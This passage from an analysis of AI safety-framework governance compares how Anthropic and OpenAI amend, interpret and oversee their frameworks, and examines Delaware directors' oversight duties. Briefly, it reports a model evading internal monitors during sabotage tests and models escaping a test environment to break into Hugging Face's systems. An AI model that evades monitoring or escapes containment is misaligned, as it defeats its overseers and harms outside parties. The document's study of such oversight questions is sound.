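A company can sometimes amend its charter quickly. Under the Delaware Code, stockholders can act without a meeting or advance notice if holders of enough shares sign a written consent, unless the charter forbids it. Directors can also act in writing, but all of them must sign, so one who refuses can force a meeting. A private company with a few friendly investors could amend its charter in an afternoon and tell the remaining stockholders afterwards. A listed company with thousands of stockholders would usually need a meeting. Putting a provision in the charter therefore ensures that more people must agree to change it, but doesn't guarantee the public time to react.

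The charter and bylaws are the easiest documents to sue over, because the Delaware Code specifically allows suits to enforce them in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. The Code has no such provision for safety frameworks or other voluntary policies. A person who owns no stock but fears harm from the model would have little chance of enforcing any of the company's internal documents.

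Stockholders can get more information if the board, rather than management, controls the promise. They can demand board minutes and the papers that directors received if they have a proper purpose connected with their investment, and they can go to court if the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days. Executives' internal messages are much harder to obtain, because a stockholder generally has to show a compelling need for records outside the statutory list. Stockholders might therefore never learn why a chief executive acting alone deleted the promise, but if the board approved the deletion, they could ask to see what management had told the directors.

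## When the same executives write, interpret, amend and apply the rules

A developer's amendment clause applies only when the framework's text changes. The company can also change what the framework requires without editing the text, or move a promise into another document and change it there. Suppose a framework contains the sentence "we will test every major new model before release", and the company wants to release a model this week without testing it. It has at least four options.

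- It can amend the framework by deleting the sentence.
- It can interpret the sentence so that it doesn't cover the model, for example by deciding that the model is an update to an older one and not "major".
- It can make an exception, accepting that the sentence applies but releasing the model anyway and testing it next month.
- It can relocate the promise, by changing the sentence to "we will test models as our testing guide requires" and then editing the guide.

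The public gets the same untested model in every case. Under Anthropic's rules, the board would have to approve the deletion and the new reference to the guide, but not later edits to the guide or a new reading of "major". An exception is riskier for the company because, unless the framework allows for it, releasing the model would be a breach that employees could report and an outside reviewer could record. A company that wants to depart from its framework therefore has good reason to look for a convenient interpretation first.

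### Anthropic's placeholder tests

Anthropic has described one case in which the line between interpretation and amendment was unclear. Its first RSP specified placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own, and set the benchmark at tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In 2024 the company tested its models with different tasks without amending the policy. Anthropic later wrote that an ambiguity in the policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update", and listed this among the cases where it had not met the full letter of the policy. It defended the new tasks as a stronger test of the same ability and judged the risk minimal.

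The new tasks were probably an improvement, and the word "placeholder" suggests that Anthropic always expected to replace the old ones. But if the stricter reading was right, the change needed the board's approval after the company consulted the Trust. Whoever at Anthropic chose the looser reading also decided, in doing so, that no vote was necessary. Outsiders learned of the question in October 2024, when the company disclosed it voluntarily in a review of its first year under the policy.

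Version 2.0, which Anthropic published the same month, resolved the ambiguity and ended the board's advance approval of tests. The company now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, instead of running prespecified tests. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be more cautious than the threshold required.

These are reasonable arguments, but when the board lost its vote to approve tests in advance, it also lost the power to decide which results would count before anyone had seen a score. Staff put together an affirmative case after the scores are in, and under version 2.2 the chief executive and the RSO then decided whether that case was good enough.

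In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive wherever the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, and to try to clear up the ambiguity in the next update. The second promise was valuable because it would have turned each private interpretation into an amendment that the board had to approve, though somewhat late. In version 3.4, the RSO still makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", but Anthropic no longer promises to try to clear up ambiguities in the next update.

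Anthropic has continued to clarify the text anyway. In version 3.0, it described a threshold at which AI would compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or merely doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. In its example, a normal year brings a ninefold increase in "effective scaleup", which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase.

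Anthropic therefore chose the reading that is harder to meet. The Responsible Scaling Officer could have made that choice in a memo, but Anthropic made it openly, in an amendment that needed the board's approval and came with a redline.

### OpenAI's instruction to halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until a standard for the model's safeguards existed. In August 2026, whether OpenAI could continue some work on Astra depended on how it read that requirement.

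The uncertainty about Astra's level is a weak defence, because OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework in May that it had cautiously treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. If it had done the same with Astra, the instruction would have applied from early August.

A better defence is that OpenAI's new security controls were the missing standard. On this reading, it specified the standard and met the condition for continuing in a single announcement on 7 August. The framework doesn't clearly forbid that, but a reader in 2025 would probably have expected "halt further development" to mean a longer stop.

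OpenAI then made another major judgment without revising its framework. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the framework's condition for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, and that it was better than its predecessor at respecting security restrictions. OpenAI may well have weighed this evidence correctly. But the April 2025 framework gives examples of sufficient safeguards only for High models, so the decision to release a Critical one depended almost entirely on how the company interpreted "sufficiently minimize".

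OpenAI wrote new rules in August but put them in a blog post rather than in its Preparedness Framework. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is more specific than most of the framework. But the framework's amendment clause doesn't cover the blog post, so OpenAI could relax the 30-minute limit without asking the Safety Advisory Group for a recommendation.

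### Promises that move to another document

Anthropic made the largest known move of this kind in version 3.0, when it put its plans for better safeguards into the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company had expected to require security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its most capable models. According to GovAI, that level of security now appears only among the recommendations for the whole industry. The Roadmap contains nearer-term goals, such as "moonshot" research projects on unusual ways to secure a model.

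The Roadmap is "subject to change", and Anthropic changed it within six weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched the moonshot projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for running them. This was a sensible update, but the company could use the same process to drop a goal it had missed, without a board vote.

The RSP provides a partial safeguard by repeating several of the company's goals in a table, including one to keep logs of all critical AI development work and search them for security threats. If Anthropic deleted that goal from the Roadmap, the two documents would disagree until the board approved a matching change to the RSP. However, Anthropic describes this part of the table as only an overview of commitments it has made elsewhere.

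OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion, meaning the risk that a model could manipulate people's beliefs. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, including through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and through limits on political campaigning with its products. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

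Persuasion no longer has a capability threshold that could delay a release under the Preparedness Framework. A year later, OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. The company called its approach exploratory and did not set the numbered risk tiers it uses for other dangers.

Moving details out of a framework can be good drafting, since a board shouldn't have to approve every new setting in a monitoring system. The move is a problem when it turns a firm promise into a goal, or when the people the rules were supposed to restrain can edit the new document alone.

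### Lower requirements when a competitor takes more risk

A framework can also let its developer lower the requirements without amending or violating the text. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

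This makes some sense. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's unprotected model, refusing that help in ChatGPT protects fewer people.

But the conditions are weaker than they look. The more dangerous the competitor's model is, the less OpenAI's model adds to the overall risk, so the condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the danger is greatest. The condition that OpenAI be more protective than the competitor is also easy to meet if the competitor has no safeguards. If every developer had this clause, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the most reckless one.

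OpenAI doesn't name anyone to confirm the facts, and it doesn't set a deadline for the public acknowledgement. The chief executive or a designee would have the final say, as with other decisions under the framework.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards for a particular release, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge it publicly if this makes the group more lenient.

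According to GovAI, Anthropic's first RSP let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might then lower its own required safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This appeared in a footnote to the amendment clause, which suggests that the board would have had to approve lowering the safeguards.

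Under version 3.4, the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This is a much stronger check than OpenAI's. Its weakness is that the chief executive and the RSO, who normally approve Risk Reports themselves, would presumably decide whether the argument's role was "major".

Anthropic has also promised to match its competitors' overall protection, and to delay its own work until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether such a promise applies and will have to use its best judgment, so the promise depends heavily on who makes that judgment.

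### Who holds which power

At both companies, a few people hold most of these powers.

| Task | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve amendments | Board | Chief executive or designee |
| Interpret the text | RSO | Safety Advisory Group on whether a model is covered; otherwise not stated |
| Accept the risk and decide on deployment | Chief executive and RSO; board and Trust must also approve some Risk Reports | Chief executive or designee, on the advisory group's recommendation |
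| Provide staff and money | RSO oversees | Chief executive or designee |
| Receive reports of breaches | RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO; a director if the report is about the RSO | Not stated; staff use a separate company policy |
| Check that the company followed the rules | RSO; internal reviews; an outside reviewer about once a year | Safety Advisory Group; the board's committee can demand reports |

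Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the widest range of duties. The officer helps write amendments, interprets the current text, approves decisions about models and oversees how the company carries out the policy. The officer is also the first person named to receive complaints about any of this work. The chief executive shares the power to propose amendments and to approve Risk Reports. The board is involved mainly when the text changes.

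The directors also hear about some decisions later than they used to. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO had to share a decision to deploy a model with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Under version 3.4, they share a Risk Report "promptly" after it is approved. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the RSP doesn't require the board to see the analysis first.

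There are checks on these executives, and some have become stronger. Version 2.2 named the RSO as the only recipient of anonymous staff reports of breaches, except when a report was about the RSO. Staff now always have a choice of recipients. Management must update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it found unsubstantiated, and must promptly notify the board of a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. The company also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Since February 2026, employees have been able to ask informally whether something might violate the policy.

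The RSP doesn't treat reports about the chief executive the same way as reports about the RSO. An executive who doesn't answer to the RSO may well answer to the chief executive, so the choice of recipients offers less protection when a report concerns the chief executive.

Most of these checks also depend on what the policy means. If the RSO has decided that a new test doesn't need an amendment, an employee who reports it as a breach is challenging the RSO's interpretation, and the RSP doesn't specify who settles that dispute. The yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and an interpretation might leave no record for the reviewer to check.

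At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee holds most of the powers in the table. The Safety Advisory Group is the main internal check, but it both recommends what to do with each model and oversees whether the company follows the framework. It would therefore be checking how well the company had followed the group's own advice.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't promise a regular outside review of whether it followed its framework, although it may ask third parties to test its models and safeguards.

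### Would separate roles work better?

The usual argument for dividing these powers is that executives answer for the company's revenue and competitive position, so they have a reason to interpret costly rules loosely. Anthropic has made a version of this argument about itself. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's justifications for version 3.0 of its policy was that the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since this would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

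Events in February 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether that incentive had any effect. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed that threshold, along with the company's duty to show it had reduced the related risks to acceptable levels.

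Self-interest is a good reason to want a check on executives, but it doesn't show that they acted in bad faith. A suspicious reader could think Anthropic abandoned a rule just as it started to constrain the company, but Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it didn't read its policy as requiring. In August, OpenAI's executives also accepted a delay to frontier research and new monitoring that takes up roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors.

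Splitting the roles reduces the problem of self-interest only if the second person has different incentives. An RSO whose career depends on the chief executive would add little independence, and directors may care about the share price too. The Trust is better placed on this point because its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

A second reader is useful even if everyone is honest, because people who write a sentence tend to see the meaning they intended. Everyone who approved version 3.0 missed the ambiguity in Anthropic's research threshold, but outside readers noticed it soon after publication. They could do so because the sentence was public, whereas the question about the placeholder tests was how Anthropic had applied its policy in private, which they could not see.

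Separating these kinds of roles is common elsewhere. The person who keeps a company's accounts doesn't normally audit them, and banks usually have risk managers who are separate from the traders. AI developers apply the same principle to their own computer systems. OpenAI, for example, requires separation of duties in access to its systems and wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. It is a little strange that one person can change the safety framework when changing an important server should take more than one person's approval.

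The comparison with auditing is limited because auditors can apply detailed accounting standards, while nobody has equivalent standards for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough. Anthropic also reports that no well-established organisations exist to review its Risk Reports. An outside interpreter would often just replace the RSO's judgment with their own, and might know less.

Expertise is therefore a strong reason to let executives and their staff make technical decisions, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether a change needs an amendment. Someone who didn't know how to test a model's autonomy could still have read Anthropic's first RSP and given a useful opinion on whether the board had to approve the new tasks.

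The need for speed is also a better reason to let executives tighten safeguards on their own than to let them loosen safeguards. OpenAI announced its first controls on Astra the day after concluding that the model might be Critical, and waiting for a committee would have been foolish. But executives rarely need to reinterpret a framework to be more careful than it requires. Since version 3.1, Anthropic's RSP has stated explicitly that the company may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Executives could keep the power to tighten safeguards immediately and still need someone else's agreement to an interpretation that loosens them.

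Another objection is that dividing the work makes it harder to know whom to blame. This can happen, as with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which has no named approver. A company can avoid the problem by naming one person for each task. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, which it expects would add relatively little burden. The chief executive and the RSO would still be responsible for the recommendation, and the directors for accepting it.

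The most serious objection is that boards depend on management for their information. Anthropic's directors receive Risk Reports and internal feedback from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose judgment the directors are supposed to check. When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, the board could decide before hearing from them. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board decides, and may require this later.

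A rule requiring the board to approve new interpretations would have the same weakness, because management would submit only the interpretations it recognised as new. Under such a rule, the directors would have learned of the placeholder tests only if someone had noticed the ambiguity and told them. Employees who receive the unredacted Risk Reports could do this, and any of them can report a concern anonymously.

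## Board approval and directors' duty of oversight

Directors owe their company fiduciary duties, which legally require them to act carefully and loyally on its behalf. If a board votes on a safety framework, those duties apply to the vote, and the minutes should show which directors supported the change and what management told the board. But Delaware's courts, whose rulings apply to the boards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet, mostly examine whether directors informed themselves and paid attention. They rarely ask whether a decision was wise, so board approval does more to prevent careless amendments than deliberate ones.

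### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves before making a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision would benefit the company. A stockholder who challenges the decision has to rebut this presumption, for example by showing that most of the directors stood to gain personally or were grossly negligent in gathering information. Otherwise the court upholds the decision unless it had no rational business purpose.

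The usual justification for the rule is that judges have no special talent for running companies, and that directors would avoid worthwhile risks if they had to pay for every bad outcome. The rule protects directors who consider a matter and decide to do nothing, but not those who never considered it. Stockholders can challenge that neglect under a separate duty of oversight.

### The duty of oversight

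Directors' duty of oversight comes from a stockholders' lawsuit over Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. In 1996, while approving a settlement of the lawsuit, the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* describes the hurdle for claims that directors breached this duty as very high.

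In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty and held that directors breach it if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The bank in that case had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees hadn't reported suspicious transactions. Its stockholders still lost, because the board had set up a reasonable system for catching such transactions.

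As Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains, stockholders alleging either breach must show bad faith, not just carelessness. This means showing that the directors knew they weren't doing their jobs or ignored red flags. The court classed such bad faith as disloyalty, which matters because a Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

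Directors are not necessarily liable when their company's reporting system fails badly. According to Delaware Litigation, a legal blog, the Delaware Supreme Court in 2016 upheld the dismissal of a suit against General Motors' directors. The directors had relied on a defect-reporting system that did not alert them to deadly ignition-switch flaws for five years.

The Delaware Supreme Court was tougher on directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* says that three people died in a listeria outbreak in 2015. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to JD Supra, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular process for management to brief it on food safety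 and no schedule for discussing the subject. Managers had received test reports showing listeria, but the board minutes recorded no discussion of them.

The court let the suit proceed. It accepted that directors have wide discretion over how to monitor a risk, but held that they must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to do so (quoted in the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). Complying with federal food safety rules wasn't enough, because a company can pass inspections without its board hearing about the results. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) argues that the ruling did not greatly change the law. But the ruling did make it much harder for directors to leave a company's central safety risk entirely to management.

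In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court let the main claims proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, though theirs is normally limited to the area they run. The head of a safety team at an AI developer could therefore breach this duty by consciously hiding a serious problem from the board. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings they received.

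A Delaware court would probably treat a catastrophic accident as a central risk for a company whose main product is AI models. But stockholders have had more success suing directors for neglecting legal duties than for taking bad business risks. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. Stockholders would therefore have a better argument if a board ignored breaches of the framework its company published under SB 53, since a breach can cost the company up to $1 million. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are voluntary, so ignoring a breach of either would look more like taking a business risk.

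### Public benefit corporations and who may sue

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

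This gives directors more room to choose safety over profit, but also to explain choosing profit over safety. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in the public benefit, so someone who fears harm from a model can't sue over how the directors balance the two.

Stockholders can sue over it only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so a moderately large investor could now meet the minimum there. OpenAI was still private when that article appeared, so the 2% minimum applied. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth close to $200 billion, which implies that 2% of the company would cost about $15 billion.

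These minimums don't apply to an ordinary oversight suit. But such a suit belongs to the company, so a stockholder must usually ask the board to bring it or show that asking would be futile. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* calls this a high bar. Any damages normally go to the company, not the people its product hurt.

### A board weakens its framework after a documented debate

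Suppose a board spends two meetings on a proposal to drop a promise to pause development. The directors read a memo from safety staff who oppose the change, question the chief executive and vote five to two in favour. The business judgment rule would probably protect them even if a model later caused serious harm, because they were informed and could reasonably believe that pausing alone would leave development to less careful competitors, as Anthropic argued when it published version 3.0 of its safety framework.

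The balancing duty wouldn't change this result at Anthropic. Its directors could weigh commercial interests against safety as long as they had no disqualifying conflict of interest, and under the statute, owning the company's stock doesn't by itself create one.

OpenAI's directors have less freedom than most. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the operating company's charter must require its board to consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Minutes showing a thorough debate about lost revenue would protect most boards, but at OpenAI they could be evidence of a breach. The directors could still argue that falling behind competitors would harm the mission, and it would be hard to prove that they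 had revenue in mind instead.

### A board approves an amendment without information

Suppose management sends directors a new framework an hour before a meeting and describes it as routine, and the board approves it unanimously without asking questions. The board could lose the protection of the business judgment rule, and at a public benefit corporation the decision wouldn't count as "informed" either. The best-known Delaware precedent is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors were grossly negligent in approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation.

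The directors might still owe no damages. If the charter excuses them from damages for carelessness, a stockholder would have to show bad faith or seek another remedy, such as a court order blocking the change. Delaware law also lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts, so Anthropic's directors could rely on a short summary from the Responsible Scaling Officer unless they had reason to distrust it.

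Courts would expect directors to prepare more for some amendments than for others. Directors would not need an expert briefing to correct a typo, but if they repeatedly approved weaker safeguards while refusing to read reports about dangerous test results, a stockholder could argue that they had consciously disregarded their duties.

### The board never adopted the framework

No general rule of Delaware law requires a board to adopt a safety framework. Directors could leave the text to management and still meet their duty of oversight if they received regular reports on the risks and responded to warnings. A board that adopted a framework but never discussed it again might be more exposed to a claim that it had breached this duty.

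If directors have no part in the framework, the danger is that nothing else brings safety to their attention. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) notes that a board may fail in its duty if it delegates compliance completely to management. An AI developer's board with no safety committee, no regular reports and no part in the framework would closely resemble Blue Bell's. Publishing a framework to satisfy SB 53 probably wouldn't help, for the same reason that complying with food safety rules didn't help Blue Bell's directors.

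A security incident at OpenAI shows why reporting to the board matters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, staff had noticed agents communicating across supposedly separate environments as early as May. In June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that OpenAI didn't have to stop it.

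It isn't publicly known whether the directors heard any of this before the break-in. If they did and ignored it, a stockholder could argue that the reports were red flags. If they didn't, a court would mainly ask whether they had made a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such things to them. OpenAI's directors would have a much stronger defense on that point than Blue Bell's did, because OpenAI has a board-level safety committee.

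### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A board's legal powers can be hard to use, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

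OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Its original members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy experts, so the committee was partly reviewing its own members' work.

In September 2024, after the review, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) stated that the committee and the full board could delay a release until their safety concerns were addressed. The company also planned an "integrated safety and security framework" that the committee would approve.

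The amendment clauses in OpenAI's two later frameworks don't include that plan, and neither requires the committee's approval. The integrated framework may have been a different document, or the committee may approve these texts without OpenAI mentioning it.

The committee has used its power over releases. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony from a trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than a description of the committee's formal powers, though outsiders don't know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

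Other delays show less about the committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns that the company's researchers had raised.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time directors had any dedicated staff. It also noted that Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on the operating company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and the committee. He has no vote on the operating company's board. His expertise should help the committee question management's evidence, but he can't replace a dedicated staff.

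### The 2025 restructuring agreements

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in exchange for commitments that included keeping the Safety and Security Committee at the Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the committee's power to halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Management therefore can't remove this power by loosening the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework.

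The agreements also require notice or approval for certain changes, but amendments to a safety framework are not on the list.

| What OpenAI wants to change | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Control of the operating company, its mission, the nonprofit's main rights under its charter, or the location of either headquarters (if leaving California) | Give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents |
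| The committee's authority, if the change is material | Give California's attorney general advance notice, with no set period |
| The contract that gives the committee its approval right, if the change is material | Send California's attorney general the amendment promptly |
| The operating company's Corporate Governance Guidelines | Get the nonprofit's written approval first |
| Corporate governance, if the change is significant | Give Delaware's attorney general advance notice |
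| The text of a safety framework | No specific requirement |

OpenAI could therefore reword a threshold for dangerous capabilities without telling either attorney general in advance. It would probably have to give notice if the rewording materially reduced the committee's authority. The Delaware condition might also cover a change in who makes safety decisions, depending on what counts as "significant".

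The contract in the table could matter more than these notice rules. Under the California memorandum, it must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the operating company's actions on safety and security. Amending a safety framework could easily be such an action, in which case the committee can block amendments that OpenAI's published clauses leave to management. But the contract isn't public, and the memorandum ties the right to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, when the committee's approval might have been limited to releases.

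The attorneys general can do more about a breach than most outsiders can. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity". Disputes under the California memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the state's written consent, so it can't repeal the committee's powers on its own.

### Scoring board oversight

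*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, tries to measure board oversight as part of a wider comparison. It scores 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

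The team scored each developer from 0% to 100% on every criterion. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, another did it for the other areas, and two more checked the scores for consistency. They used only the published frameworks, so a company could lose points for good practices it hadn't written down or gain them for promises it didn't keep. They scored whether a process was present, not how well it worked. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped one of the developers, G42, write its framework.

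On oversight by a board risk committee, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25% and the other nine scored 10% or less. On oversight by bodies outside the board, a separate criterion, Anthropic scored 75% because of the Trust, Google DeepMind scored 10% and the rest scored zero. Anthropic scored highest for governance overall, at 49%, compared with 35% for OpenAI and a median of 20%. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, not the 2026 versions.

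The score is a poor guide to who controls a framework's text. OpenAI received 90% even though its chief executive can amend the Preparedness Framework, whereas Anthropic's needs the board's approval to amend the RSP. The researchers credited OpenAI for having a dedicated committee that can review decisions and demand reports, and for the board's power to reverse management's decisions. They marked Anthropic down for having no designated risk committee, although its board approved policy changes.

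A defender of OpenAI could reply that controlling decisions is more useful than controlling the framework's text. A board might approve a framework and then let management apply it badly, but a committee that can stop a dangerous release has power whatever the framework permits. Kolter's testimony supports this view. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally accept a model's risks without a board vote. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's board make release decisions.

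But a committee that only reviews releases has to stop them one at a time, when a finished model is waiting and delay is expensive. If management has already weakened the framework, the committee must also explain why a model that meets the company's published standard shouldn't be released. Directors who vote on the framework can settle the standard earlier, when less money is at stake. OpenAI could give its committee power over both releases and the framework by adding a sentence to the Preparedness Framework's amendment clause.

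## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on amendments

Anthropic's board approves every amendment to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about amendments, so the trustees have little direct power over any particular draft. Their main power over amendments comes from choosing most of the board.

### Trustees without shares

Anthropic said in 2023 that its directors could already weigh the public interest against profit, but that only stockholders could elect, remove or sue them. It therefore created the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder", giving a special class of stock to people with no financial stake in the company's success.

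The Trust is a purpose trust, a legal arrangement that serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so these terms give management no formal say in who joins or stays. Trustees reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares.

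The Trust had four trustees and one empty seat in late October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security, joined in October.

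Only Shah remains of the original five trustees. The others included Paul Christiano, who then led an AI safety nonprofit and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical training can still notice that a draft amendment deletes a promise to pause, but they would need good advisers to notice that a reworded threshold for automated AI research has become harder for a model to reach.

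### Who elects the directors

The Trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic phased this power in. Under the 2023 plan, the number of Trust-elected directors would rise as the company passed time and funding milestones and reach a majority within four years.

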